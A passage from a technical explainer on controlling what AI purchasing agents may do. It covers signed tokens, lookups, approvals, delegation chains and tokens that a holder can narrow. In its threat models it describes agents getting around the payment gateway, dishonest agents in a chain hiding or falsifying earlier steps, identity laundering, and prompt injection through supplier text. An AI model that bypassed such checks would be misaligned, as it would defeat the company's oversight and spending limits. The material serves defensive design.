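Chan and colleagues concede that it may be hard in practice to separate agent traffic from other software traffic. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a script that reorders printer paper every month. The orders then come from conventional software that an agent wrote. Agents might also bypass the channel by using the supplier's ordinary website. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents to the channel with higher request limits and simpler interfaces, and think this may be urgent because agents are getting better at using websites designed for people. They are less worried about conventional programs using the agent channel, since those programs would have to follow the same rules as agents.

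### When a service is unavailable

An outage affects each of the four exchanges differently. If the server can't accept pushed requests, the agent can't start new tasks this way, but existing tokens still work. If introspection fails, the purchasing system can't read any opaque token, including valid ones. If the decision point is down, the gateway can't get a decision on the payment, and if the approval service is down, the manager can't confirm it.

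The gateway should block the payment in these cases. If it let payments through whenever the decision point failed to respond, an attacker could get a fraudulent payment approved by flooding the decision point with traffic. Gazitt and colleagues recommend that decision points authenticate their callers and limit the rate of requests, which makes such an attack harder.

The gateway also needs to send the harness the reason it blocked the payment. If it reports an outage as a refusal, the model may act as if the company had rejected the first supplier and order another 40 monitors from the second. A message such as "No decision available, try again at 10:30" would be safer.

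### A decision matched to the wrong request

A positive reply can contain only `{"decision": true}`. If the gateway is waiting for replies about both the $11,560 and a $30 cable and mixes them up, it may make the payment that the decision point refused. The gateway can prevent this by sending a new value in AuthZEN's `X-Request-ID` header with each request and checking for that value in the reply. The header is optional, but if the gateway sends one, the decision point must return the same value.

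When a message contains several questions, the decisions come back in the same order without individual identifiers. The gateway can tell the decision point to stop at the first refusal. If the second of three questions is refused, only two decisions come back, and the gateway must not treat the missing third as permission.

Gazitt and colleagues let the decision point sign its reply, which helps if the reply passes through a proxy. But signing only the body would add little here, because `{"decision": true}` is identical for every payment the company allows. The signed content would also need to include the request identifier or a hash of the question.

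### A payment changed after approval

Suppose the manager approves $11,560 for the first supplier, and the harness then submits $11,960. With CIBA, the new token can contain the approved amount and payee, so the gateway can refuse a payment that differs in either. The gateway must also forward exactly the payment it checked. If it reads the amount from one field and the payment service reads it from another, an attacker could put the approved amount in the first field and a different amount in the second.

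*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a way to tie an approval to the request that was refused. Its procedure also lets the gateway start the approval, which CIBA doesn't allow. The document is Draft 1, from June 2026, and may change.

1. The decision point refuses the payment but adds an `access_request` object to show that someone could approve it. The object has an expiry time, and the reply includes a protected token or an identifier that links back to the refusal.
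2. The gateway sends the refused payment and this link to an approval service. The service must reject the submission if the two don't match.
3. The service returns a task handle, which the gateway can use to check progress for minutes or days, even after a restart.
4. Once someone approves, the gateway asks the decision point again and includes the approval in `context`.
5. The decision point checks that the approval applies to this payment and is still valid, then evaluates the payment under current policy.

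The decision point can still refuse in step 5, for example if the finance department suspended the supplier while the manager was reading. The draft doesn't specify how the service reaches the approver or what she sees, so the company would still need something like the phone screen above. If the service asks for information that an automated gateway doesn't have, such as a business reason for the payment, the gateway must not make it up.

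Where the amount appears in the question can affect which amounts the approval covers. The draft always ties an approval to the subject, resource and action, but ties it to a field in `context` only if the decision point has marked that field as relevant in a protected way. If the company put the amount in `context` and the decision point didn't mark it this way, the approval for $11,560 might also cover $11,960. The example above avoids this by putting the amount in `action`.

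An approval can also be too broad. McGuinness allows one approval to cover a class of future requests, which could reduce prompts by orders of magnitude for an agent that makes many requests. That would suit an agent that needs to read hundreds of similar documents. For a payment, the company should record that the approval is valid only once, or the agent might be able to pay the same invoice twice.

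### A route around the lookup

The decision point can only block payments that the gateway sends it for checking. If the payment service also accepts requests directly from the harness, an agent can skip the gateway, avoiding both the policy check and the approval prompt on the manager's phone. This can happen without anyone intending it. The company may have left an older interface running, or the agent may find a bulk payment upload page after the gateway rejects its first attempt.

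One common shortcut, having the gateway pass the agent's token on to the payment service, creates such a route because the service has to accept that token and the harness holds a copy. Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding tokens this way because it makes theft and misuse easier. They suggest that the tool exchange the agent's token for a new one for the service behind it. The payment service could then accept only tokens issued to the gateway and refuse the agent's own.

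This wouldn't help if the manager had saved the company's card on the supplier's website and the agent could operate her browser. The supplier would charge the card without contacting the gateway, so the company would have to remove the card or have its bank require a separate approval for each charge.

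## Choosing between the two channels

A lookup takes time and sometimes fails, even if no payment can bypass it. A signed token needs no lookup but may be out of date. The table compares both with limits that the manager types into the prompt.

| | Text that the model reads | Signed token, checked offline | Lookup before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | As old as the text | As old as the token | Current, unless the receiver stores answers |
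| Added delay | None | The time to verify a signature | A network exchange for each lookup |
| Dependence on another service | None | Only for new tokens and keys | Every action waits for an answer |
| Disclosure | The model may repeat it to anyone | Every recipient can read an unencrypted token | Each caller can get a different answer, but the service learns about every action |
| Resistance to a compromised agent | None | The agent can't raise its limits, but can use them in full until the token expires | The agent can't raise its limits, and the company can stop it at once |
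| Matching information to an action | Left to the model | The limits arrive with the request | The reply needs an identifier or a hash of the question |

### Calls that get through after a withdrawal

To calculate the difference in freshness, suppose an agent makes two calls a second, far more than the monitor order needs. Its tokens last 300 seconds, the harness gets a new one whenever the old one expires, and the receiving services check them offline. The company then withdraws the agent's permission, and the authorization server stops issuing tokens.

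The agent can continue until its last token expires. If the server issued that token just before the withdrawal, the agent has 300 seconds left, enough for 600 more calls. On average, the token has 150 seconds left, enough for 300 calls. If the harness renewed its tokens a minute early, the average would rise to 360 calls, because the current token would always have at least 60 seconds left.

If the services look up each token and store the answer for 30 seconds, the worst case falls to 60 calls and the average to 30. If the company instead sends a withdrawal notice that reaches them within five seconds, about 10 calls get through. If the services look up the token again for every call, only a call already in progress could succeed.

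The company could also issue 30-second tokens, which have the same worst case as the 30-second cache. But the harness would then need ten times as many tokens, and an outage of the authorization server would stop the agent within 30 seconds. A 300-second token can let an agent continue for up to 300 seconds after its permission is withdrawn, but it also lets a legitimate agent work through a short outage.

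*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the specification for token lookups, lets the designer decide how long to cache an answer. A service must not store an answer beyond the token's expiry time, and highly sensitive systems can turn caching off. The purchasing system can reasonably cache a token's active status for a few seconds, but it shouldn't cache the approval of an $11,560 payment, because the agent could then make the same payment again.

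The number of calls is only a rough measure of harm. Six hundred searches of a supplier's catalogue would cost the company little, while a single payment could cost it $11,560. The most damaging action a token allows is therefore a better guide to how long the token should last than the agent's usual activity.

### The cost of asking

Suppose also that each lookup takes 20 milliseconds, though the company would have to measure its own times, including the slowest replies. If the purchasing system checks the token's status, the company's policy, the supplier's standing and the remaining budget in sequence, each order takes 80 milliseconds longer. That hardly matters for an agent whose model takes seconds to choose its next step, but it would matter for a program that makes thousands of small calls in a row. With a 30-second cache, the system in the example would query each service only once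 every 60 calls, so the average delay from each service would fall to a third of a millisecond per call.

Lower reliability may be the larger drawback. If each of the four services answers 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four answer about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). Over a 30-day month, each service is unavailable for about 43 minutes, but at least one of the four is unavailable for nearly three hours. If an agent makes two calls a second, about 690 of its 172,800 daily calls would lack at least one answer.

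Sending the four questions at the same time would cut the delay to that of the slowest reply, but the order would still need all four answers. If the services share a database and usually fail together, the combined figure would be closer to 99.9%.

### Failing open and failing closed

An enforcement point fails open if it lets an action through when it gets no answer, and fails closed if it blocks the action. In the example, failing open would let about 690 calls a day through without a full check, while failing closed would block those calls, most of them presumably legitimate. These averages exclude outages that an attacker causes deliberately.

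The company can choose whether each action fails open or closed. A catalogue search can fail open, because an unchecked search does little damage. An irreversible payment should fail closed. A purchase order is harder to decide, because failing closed during an outage at 16:50 on Friday could make the agent miss the manager's 17:00 deadline. The purchasing system could hold the order and ask someone in finance to release it by hand.

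Accepting small orders during an outage based on the token alone, say up to $500 each, is risky because without the running total, the purchasing system can't determine how many the agent has placed. In three minutes, an agent making two calls a second could place 360 orders, worth up to $180,000. A safer exception would allow one small order per task and require the purchasing system to keep count.

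The software also has to distinguish an outage from other errors. Under Richer's specification, every lookup returns the error code 401 if the purchasing system's own password has expired. A system that fails open on every error would then accept orders unchecked until somebody noticed.

### How telephone networks separated signals from speech

Engineers often justify a separate control channel by pointing to the telephone network. American long-distance exchanges used to send each other control tones over the same circuits that carried callers' voices. A 2,600 Hz tone meant that a line was free. A caller who played it into the handset made the distant exchange disconnect the call, while his own exchange kept the line open. He could then play the tones for a new number and often avoid the charge. John Draper did this with a toy whistle from a cereal box, as Schneier recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control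 Path Insecurity* (2024).

AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could imitate the new ones too. The lasting solution was to send the signals over a separate data link. Ritchie and Menard (1978) report in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* that the first link in AT&T's new system opened in May 1976 between exchanges in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. They expected the system to serve about 80% of the circuits between long-distance exchanges by 1985. Signalling System 7 (SS7), which also separates signals from speech, became a standard in the 1980s.

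Fraud was only one of AT&T's reasons. Ritchie and Menard also list slow signalling, the small number of available signals, interference, and the cost of equipment at both ends of every voice channel. A call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect, and they expected the new system to cut this to about two seconds. The separate channel was therefore faster for telephones, but it adds a delay for the monitor order, because the token arrives with the request.

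The new system also had to match each call's signals to a working voice circuit. When the tones travelled over the voice circuit, their arrival showed that the circuit worked. With a separate link, the exchanges could set up a call even if the callers couldn't hear each other. A companion article to Ritchie and Menard's, by Dahlbom and Ryan, describes how the exchange sent a test tone down the voice circuit for every call and checked that it came back. The request identifiers in AuthZEN serve a similar purpose.

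Separating the signals didn't make them secure either. SS7 has no authentication or encryption because its designers assumed that only trusted operators would have access, according to *SS7* by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. Attackers have used this to intercept messages and track people's locations. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* describes covert surveillance that still exploits the trust between operators. A decision point that answered anyone on the company's network would have the same weakness, so both sides of a lookup need to prove their identity.

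### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with telephones applies to text that a model reads, because a line in the supplier's quotation can imitate an instruction much as a whistle imitated a control tone. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, makes the same comparison. It also asks whether an actor who finds a wedding vow smuggled into his script would be bound by it in real life if he spoke it on set.

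But AT&T's solution isn't available for the model itself. Schneier argues that a language model is useful because what it reads changes what it does, so nobody can yet separate its instructions from its data. He is more hopeful than David C that a researcher will eventually find a way. In a later article, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), he and his coauthors treat prompt injection as the first of seven steps in an attack. They advise designers to assume that the first step will succeed and to block the later ones, partly by restricting what an agent may do.

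A separate channel can enforce such a restriction only if ordinary software applies the answer. A limit that the harness looked up and pasted into the prompt would be no safer than one the manager typed there.

The comparison with the telephone network fails for signed fields, although they travel in the same request as the order. The network was vulnerable because callers could produce valid control signals, but an attacker can't forge the authorization server's signature. The closest parallel is a stolen bearer token, which an attacker can reuse much as callers could play back recorded tones.

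### A mixed design for the monitor order

The company can use both channels. It can embed an identifier and signed facts that stay the same during the task, then use the identifier to look up facts that change or that others shouldn't see. Raut's draft divides information about agents in a similar way.

| Information | Channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, agent and task identifier | Embedded | They stay the same, and the purchasing system needs the identifier to look up the rest |
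| `type`, `locations`, `actions` | Embedded | A system can reject a misdirected token without asking anyone |
| `item`, `max_quantity` | Embedded | The manager has fixed them, and they reveal little beyond the order itself |
| `order_before` | Embedded | Any system with a clock can check it |
| `currency`, `max_unit_price`, `max_total`, `total_includes_freight` | Looked up | A supplier that saw them could raise its price |
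| `suppliers` | Looked up | The finance department may suspend one, and neither should learn who its competitor is |
| Money spent and monitors ordered so far | Looked up | They change with every order |
| Whether the task is still active | Looked up | The manager may cancel it at any time |
| Purpose of the order | Looked up | The company can store the manager's own words, and the supplier doesn't need them |
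| Supplier's bank account, and whether a payment is reversible | Looked up | The company's records are more reliable than the agent's account and may change |
| Manager's approval of a payment | Embedded in a new token | It applies to one amount and one payee |

The permission in the token then becomes shorter:

```json
{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "locations": ["https://purchasing.example.com/orders"],
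  "actions": ["create"],
  "item": "monitor",
  "max_quantity": 40,
  "order_before": "2026-11-13T17:00:00-05:00",
  "task_id": "T-5306",
  "limits_hash": "..."
}
```

When an order arrives, the purchasing system would proceed as follows:

1. It verifies the token and compares the item, quantity and time with the embedded limits. It can refuse 60 monitors or 40 graphics cards without a lookup.
2. It sends the task identifier, supplier, quantity, unit price and total to the company's task register.
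3. The register checks that the task is active and the supplier still approved, compares the order with the remaining limits, and reserves the money. It does all this in one step, so two orders can't claim the same part of the budget.
4. The register returns its decision and the approved limits, along with the identifier of the request.
5. The purchasing system compares the limits with `limits_hash` and creates the order if they match.

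The hash protects against changes to the register. Without it, anyone able to edit the register could raise `max_total` from 12,000 to 21,000, and the token would still be valid. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, recommend binding a fact at the earliest point where someone can verify it, carrying that binding to the end, and checking it again before the action. For the manager's limits, the earliest point is the consent page, so the authorization server would compute the hash when she approves them. Jiang and colleagues add that an encrypted connection can't replace this binding, because a proxy that decrypts and forwards data could change the data. Their Internet-Draft, dated June 2026, expires on 24 December 2026.

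Someone could easily work out the limits from a plain hash by hashing guesses, as with a supplier name. The authorization server should therefore include a long random value in the hash and store that value in the register. The register then returns the value to the purchasing system with the limits.

If the changing facts are kept in one register, each order needs one lookup instead of four. Under the earlier assumptions, that lookup takes 20 milliseconds and gets an answer 99.9% of the time. When the register doesn't answer, the purchasing system must refuse the order, because it can't check the remaining budget any other way. For an agent that only searches catalogues, the company could do without the register and accept up to 600 more searches after the agent's permission is withdrawn.

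## Passing permissions down a chain of agents

A short token and a task register are enough for one agent. But suppose the purchasing agent asks the company's freight agent, which compares carriers and books deliveries, to have the monitors delivered to the office. The $11,560 order leaves $440 of the budget, so the freight agent needs permission to book one delivery for at most $440, but not to buy monitors.

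If the purchasing agent passed on its own token, the freight agent could place orders too. Each handover should instead follow the rule of attenuation, under which an agent passes on no more authority than it holds, and usually less. Both agents belong to one trust domain, a set of systems under a single security policy. Passing authority to an agent at another company would need further arrangements, because that company's systems follow a different policy.

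### Acting for the manager or as the manager

OAuth's standard way to trade one token for another is Token Exchange, which became RFC 8693 in January 2020. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describes the procedure. For the delivery, it could work like this:

1. The freight agent's harness sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the manager. It can add an actor token, which identifies the freight agent.
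2. The harness also names the system it wants to call and the scope it needs.
3. The server checks the tokens, applies the company's policy and issues a new token.

If the harness sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token names the manager alone, and the freight booking system can't distinguish the agent from her. With both tokens, the server can record a delegation:

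```json
{
  "sub": "manager-417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "freight-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"}
  }
}
```

The `sub` claim still names the manager. The outer `act` claim names the freight agent as the current actor, and the nested `act` claim names the agent before it. The manager's own token can contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party that may act for her. The server can use this claim to refuse an exchange by any other agent.

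The booking system may base its decision on the manager and the freight agent, but not on the purchasing agent, because the standard treats earlier actors as informational only. The restriction is sensible because RFC 8693 has no common rules for building or checking the history, as *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out. One server might list every earlier agent and another might list none. A booking system that accepted requests only if `purchasing-agent` appeared in the history would depend on a record that each server may keep differently.

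Token Exchange doesn't guarantee attenuation either. Jones suggests narrow scopes and short lifetimes but leaves the decision to each server's policy. A client can also accidentally request more access than intended, because the standard combines every requested scope with every requested system. If the harness requests `create` and `cancel` at both the purchasing system and the booking system, it requests four permissions, including one to cancel the monitor order. It should request a token for one system at a time.

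### The token before and after the handover

Within a company, one request may pass through many services. Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describes tokens that preserve the user's identity and the authorization context along the way. This is version 11 of a draft by the IETF's OAuth working group, dated 30 July 2026. Raut's draft extends these tokens with a claim for agents, `agentic_ctx`. The handover to the freight agent would take six steps:

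1. The purchasing agent's harness calls the company's gateway with an access token.
2. The gateway exchanges that token at the transaction token service, a special service that issues these tokens within the trust domain.
3. The gateway forwards the request and the new transaction token to the freight agent.
4. The freight agent's harness presents the transaction token to the service and requests a replacement.
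5. The service confirms that the caller is a registered agent, updates the claims and issues the replacement.
6. The harness calls the booking system, which verifies the signature and evaluates the claims.

The token in step 3 might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.example.com",
  "aud": "example.com",
  "exp": 1794409500,
  "txn": "c41e-77b0",
  "sub": "manager-417",
  "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"},
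  "scope": "orders.create freight.book",
  "req_wl": "gateway.example.com",
  "tctx": {"task_id": "T-5306"},
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "proximate_agent": {"id": "purchasing-agent"},
    "originator": {"id": "purchasing-agent"},
    "chain_metadata": {
      "hop_count": 1,
      "min_assurance_level": "medium"
    }
  }
}
```

The replacement in step 5 would be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.example.com",
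  "aud": "example.com",
  "exp": 1794409500,
  "txn": "c41e-77b0",
  "sub": "manager-417",
  "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"},
  "scope": "freight.book",
  "req_wl": "gateway.example.com,freight-agent.example.com",
  "tctx": {"task_id": "T-5306"},
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "proximate_agent": {"id": "freight-agent"},
    "originator": {"id": "purchasing-agent"},
    "chain_metadata": {
      "hop_count": 2,
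      "min_assurance_level": "medium"
    }
  }
}
```

The service must not change `sub`, `act`, `txn` or `aud`. Every system on the route can therefore trace the request back to this manager and the purchasing agent, and an investigator can use `txn` to connect the log entries. The service adds the freight agent's address to `req_wl`, the list of programs that have requested a token.

`proximate_agent` names the agent nearest to the system receiving the call, so the service updates this claim at each handover. `originator` always names the agent that started the chain. In this example it repeats `act`, but an agent that starts work on a schedule, without a user, normally has no `act` claim, and `originator` then preserves that agent's name.

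`hop_count` goes up by one at each agent. The service must refuse a replacement once the count passes a maximum that the company sets. Without a maximum, the freight agent could ask the purchasing agent for lighter monitors, the purchasing agent could ask for a new freight quotation, and the two could repeat this indefinitely.

The minimum assurance level is the rating of the least trusted agent in the chain so far, on a scale the company defines. If the company rates the purchasing agent "medium" and the freight agent "high", the level stays at "medium". An agent rated "low" would reduce it to "low" for the rest of the chain. This prevents what Raut calls identity laundering, in which an untrusted agent sends its request through a trusted one to get past a check.

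In plain Token Exchange, the outer `act` claim names the current actor, but in a transaction token it keeps naming the first agent. A booking system could easily apply the Token Exchange rule to a transaction token and mistake the freight agent's call for the purchasing agent's.

### Who does the narrowing

A replacement token can drop permissions but not add them, so the first token must contain every permission that any later agent will need. The purchasing agent never books freight itself, but its token must include `freight.book` so that the freight agent can obtain that permission.

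The draft also doesn't require the replacement token to have a narrower scope. The freight agent receives a token that still permits monitor orders, and its own harness requests the replacement. A malicious harness could request to keep both scopes. The company should therefore program the token service to give the freight agent only `freight.book`, whatever the harness requests.

Neither token contains the $440 limit. If the company added a field such as `max_freight` to `agentic_ctx`, any receiving system that didn't recognise the field would have to ignore it. It would be safer for the booking system to use `task_id` to look up the remaining budget in the task register.

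### The agent attribute store

In step 5, the token service must find out whether its caller is an agent. Raut recommends an agent attribute store for this, which could be an existing service catalogue, a registry of agents or a policy engine. The store holds at least an identifier and a readable name for each agent, plus an assurance level if the company uses them. It can also hold the changing facts that servers look up during a task. These facts must come from the company's deployment systems, not from the agent's description of itself.

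Errors in the store affect the tokens. Anyone who can edit the store could raise an unreliable agent's rating from "low" to "high". If the company forgot to register the freight agent, the token service would treat it as ordinary software and leave `agentic_ctx` unchanged. The hop count would stay at 1, and the purchasing agent would still be listed as the nearest agent.

The same thing happens if an agent skips the replacement and uses the token it received. The signature is valid, but the chain data is out of date. Companies that base decisions on the hop count or assurance level must require replacement. Where replacement is optional, as Raut notes, the hop count is only a lower bound. The booking system could catch a skipped replacement by comparing `proximate_agent` with the identity the caller proved when it connected.

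In a longer chain, `agentic_ctx` names only the first and the nearest agent. `req_wl` lists other programs but doesn't show which of them are agents. The token service handles every exchange, so its log is the best place to reconstruct the whole chain, and the draft recommends that companies keep such a log.

### Chains that each agent signs

A receiving system that needs the full route at the time of the request can't wait for someone to search a log. Prasad and colleagues propose a standard way to include it in the token. Their Internet-Draft, version 01 from 15 June 2026, expires on 17 December 2026. It lets a company choose how much of the chain each recipient learns:

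- Full disclosure lists every agent. In an emergency change to critical software, for example, the deployment service may need to confirm that both the incident commander and the security approver took part.
- Subset disclosure lists only the agents that the recipient may know about, in their original order.
- Actor-only disclosure names just the current agent. In a bank's payment process, the fraud check may only need to know that the sanctions check called it.

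Each option has a declared and a verified form, which makes six profiles. In the declared form, the recipient relies on the authorization server to record the chain accurately. In the verified form, each agent also signs its own step.

For the delivery, the freight agent's harness would sign a statement containing the workflow's identifier, the manager, the visible chain of agents, the booking system's address, the time and a hash of the chain's previous state. The authorization server should accept the statement only for a short time, typically about a minute. The server then combines a hash of the signed statement with the previous hash and puts the result in the new token. If someone later removed or reordered a step, the hashes would no longer match.

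An agent joins the chain when it acts towards another system, not when it receives a token. If a profile discloses the necessary steps, the booking system can refuse a delivery that didn't come through the purchasing agent. Plain Token Exchange doesn't allow the booking system to refuse on that basis.

The signatures are useful as evidence only if the company keeps the signed statements and the keys needed to check them. When the token hides part of the chain, an agent signs only the part it can see, so a dishonest authorization server could still misrepresent the rest.

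Other drafts address parts of the same problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common structure for the `act` claim across several types of token. The April 2026 version expires on 1 November 2026. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (IETF, 2026), an individual proposal that expires on 29 October 2026, observes that a visible chain doesn't include independently signed evidence of earlier steps. In a companion proposal posted at the IETF, each agent signs proof of its own participation and the target it authorized, and hashes link these proofs.

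### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

All these designs need a server at every handover. Macaroons, a token format that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. They do this with HMACs. For the delivery, the calculation would be:

```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "task T-5306")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = book_freight")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "price <= 440")
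```

The company's server uses its secret key K to compute `s0` from the text "task T-5306", then gives the text and `s0` to the purchasing agent. The agent's harness adds two restrictions, the second of which is a price limit. It computes `s1` from the first restriction with `s0` as the key, and `s2` from the second with `s1` as the key. It passes all three lines of text and `s2` to the freight agent, but keeps `s0` and `s1`. To remove the price limit, the freight agent would need `s1`, which it can't work out from `s2`. The booking system repeats the calculation from K, compares the result with `s2` and checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

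The freight agent can add its own restrictions in the same way. The holder can also add a restriction that requires proof from another service, such as confirmation that the manager approved the carrier.

As with other HMACs, a system that can check a macaroon can also forge one. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this with public-key signatures. The server signs the original permission, and each block of the token contains a public key for checking the next block. The holder receives the matching private key, signs one more block with it and passes on a fresh private key for the block after that. Any system with the server's public key can verify the whole token. Biscuit's restrictions are short logical rules:

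```text
check if operation("book_freight");
check if price($p), $p <= 440;
```

Both formats have an advantage over transaction tokens here because the purchasing agent narrows the token before handing it over, so the freight agent never holds permission to buy monitors. But no server takes part in the handover, so there is no central record of it. Like the Rego policy for the monitor order, the rule `$p <= 440` checks only one booking at a time.

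### What a dishonest agent in the middle can do

Suppose the freight agent passes part of its work to a booking agent that reserves the lorry. The table shows what a dishonest freight agent with a dishonest harness could do under each design.

| Design | What it can't change | What it can still hide or alter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Token Exchange | The contents of a signed token | If policy allows impersonation, it can obtain a token that names no agent at all |
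| Transaction tokens | The manager, the first agent and the upper limit on scope | It can hand over its own token, so that the booking agent's calls appear to be its own |
| Declared actor chain | The disclosed chain, if the authorization server is honest | With that server's help, it can add, remove or reorder earlier agents |
| Verified actor chain | Earlier steps that agents have signed and the company has kept | With the server's help, it can misrepresent steps that later agents can't see |
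| Macaroon | Restrictions that earlier holders added | It can pass on its own token without narrowing it, and nothing identifies who added a restriction |
| Biscuit | Restrictions that earlier holders added | It can do the same, because the keys for added blocks don't normally identify anyone |

No design in the table can reveal an agent that works entirely behind another. If the freight agent sends the booking agent's requests under its own credentials and passes back the replies, the chain will show only the freight agent. The company can limit the damage by giving the freight agent few permissions, since any agent behind it can use only those permissions.

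The freight agent can also misdescribe the task, for example by telling the booking agent to use an expensive carrier that pays a commission. The chain would still correctly show who took part, and each token would still permit the booking.

### Two limits of $8,000 under one of $12,000

Attenuation checks each new permission against the one it came from, but it doesn't add up separate permissions that came from the same one. Suppose the purchasing agent uses two sub-agents, one for each approved supplier. It doesn't yet know how many monitors each supplier has, but either might have 25, which would cost $7,225, so it gives each sub-agent a limit of $8,000. Both tokens are valid because each limit is below the purchasing agent's own limit of $12,000, but together the sub-agents can spend $16,000.

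If both suppliers have enough stock and each sub-agent buys as many monitors as its limit allows, the company gets 54 monitors for $15,606. The tokens alone can't prevent this. Prasad and colleagues allow a server to issue several tokens from the same point in a chain, but they don't define how information about one branch could reach another.

**Splitting the budget.** The purchasing agent could give each sub-agent $6,000. The limits then add up to $12,000, and the sub-agents don't have to coordinate. But if one supplier has 25 monitors and the other has 15, the sub-agent buying from the first supplier can afford only 20. The company ends up with 35 monitors and $1,885 unspent, although the missing five would have cost $1,445.

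Each $6,000 limit must again apply to a sub-agent's total spending, not to each order, and the purchasing agent's own limit must be reduced to zero. Token Exchange normally leaves the original token valid, so if the purchasing agent kept its limit, the three agents could spend $24,000 in total.

**Reserving from a central ledger.** The sub-agents can share the task register, which reserves money for each order. It accepts a new reservation only if

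```text
spent + already reserved + new reservation <= 12,000
```

One sub-agent reserves $7,225 for 25 monitors, and the other reserves $4,335 for 15, which leaves $440 for freight. If each asks for $8,000, the register grants only one request. The register should also count monitors, because otherwise two sub-agents that each have a valid limit of 40 could order 80 between them.

Reservations need a time limit, or a sub-agent that crashed would lock up its share of the money permanently. When the time runs out, the register should check with the purchasing system before releasing the money, because the order may have gone through even though the confirmation got lost. The sub-agents also can't order anything while the register is down.

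The company could let the sub-agents order freely and have the payment service refuse any payment that would take the total above $12,000. This puts a firm limit on the money that leaves the account, even if a sub-agent bypasses the register. The payment service only has to link both payments to task T-5306.

However, the limit takes effect only after the orders are placed. Once the payment service has paid one supplier $7,803 for 27 monitors, it refuses to pay the other the same amount. The company has still ordered 54 monitors and may owe the second supplier the money. Enforcing the limit at payment is therefore enough only when nothing commits the company before it pays, as with a prepaid service.

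For the monitor order, the ledger is the best choice, with the payment limit as a backstop. Splitting is better for sub-agents that must work offline, or when the amounts are so small that leaving some unspent doesn't matter.

### How the task changes as agents retell it

Tokens tell systems what an agent may do, but the agents usually tell each other what to do in ordinary language. Each may rewrite the task for the next one:

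| From | To | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Purchasing agent | Order 40 monitors by Friday at 17:00, for $12,000 in total |
| Purchasing agent | Freight agent | Arrange delivery of 40 monitors from two suppliers. Friday deadline, $440 left for freight |
| Freight agent | Booking agent | Deliver both shipments by Friday, up to $440 each |

The manager's deadline for placing the order has become a deadline for delivery, so the booking agent may pay for an express service that nobody wanted. The $440 for all freight has become $440 per shipment, or $880 in total. The deadline changed because the purchasing agent shortened it to two words and the freight agent misinterpreted them, not because any agent was dishonest.

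Every signature in this chain can be valid. The last token would correctly name the manager, the purchasing agent and the booking agent, with the scope `freight.book` and a hop count of 3. The signatures protect the token's claims, which don't include the instructions. Signing the instruction too would show only who wrote "$440 each". Prasad and colleagues warn that a valid chain doesn't make a request's content safe or correct. They leave the record of what agents produce or change to a separate proposal called Intent Chain.

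In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind explain why such errors may spread. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They argue that current models comply with most requests that don't break a clear safety rule. In a long chain, each agent may then pass on a small misunderstanding as an "unthinking router". A more capable agent may also overestimate what the next one knows and leave out necessary details, and the receiving agent may be too compliant to object.

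They want agents to recognise when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous, and to question the sender or ask a person. This could have helped the freight agent, since "Friday deadline" has two possible meanings. It would help the booking agent much less, because "Deliver both shipments by Friday" is wrong but unambiguous.

A better safeguard is for each agent to pass on the task identifier instead of rewriting the limits. The next agent could then read `order_before`, the remaining budget and the manager's own words from the register. An agent could add instructions for its part of the work, but the booking system would apply the registered limits. It would accept one $300 shipment and refuse a second, whatever the freight agent had written. It could still accept the express service if that cost less than $440, because no field records how fast the delivery should be.

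Tomašev and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often agents lose a constraint. Even a low rate would matter in a long chain. The monitor order has six limits: item, quantity, unit price, total, suppliers and deadline. Suppose each rewrite preserves each limit 98% of the time, and errors are independent. After three rewrites, all six limits would be intact in about 70% of tasks (0.98¹⁸).

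The company could measure how often limits actually change by sending a few hundred invented tasks through chains of one, two and three agents and comparing the final limits with the originals. As with policy translation, it should count loosened limits separately from tightened ones. Running the same tasks with the limits in structured fields would show how many of the changes come from the rewriting.

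## Working across organisations with different rules

The freight agent can look up task T-5306 in the company's register, but the supplier's sales agent can't. The company doesn't want a supplier to see its budget, and the supplier's software follows its own rules and uses its own terms. When the monitor order reaches the supplier, four values that are clear inside the company could mean something else there.

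| Value | Meaning at the buyer's company | Possible misreading at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| `manager-417` | The office manager | An employee of another customer who has the same number |
| Role `approver` | She may approve orders within her budget | She may accept new prices and credit terms for the whole account |
| Risk `medium` | A person must confirm the payment | The order can ship without a further check |
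| `approved` | She approved one payment of $11,560 | She approved this order and any later changes to it |

The supplier can fix the first problem by storing each identifier with the name of the server that issued it, since `manager-417` is unique only within one company. The other three are more dangerous because they don't cause an error. Every signature is valid, and the supplier's system applies its own meaning of `medium`.

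### Cross App Access, step by step

Many companies let their staff sign in to outside services with their work accounts. The company's identity provider, the service that checks an employee's password or passkey, sends the outside service a signed statement of who she is. If the first supplier's ordering portal accepts these statements, the company can use the same arrangement for its agent. The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, an OAuth draft that the identity company Okta promotes as Cross App Access, sets out the procedure:

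1. The manager signs in to the purchasing agent's application through the identity provider. The harness receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The harness sends the ID token back to the identity provider in a Token Exchange request. It names the supplier's authorization server and the scope it wants, such as `orders.create`.
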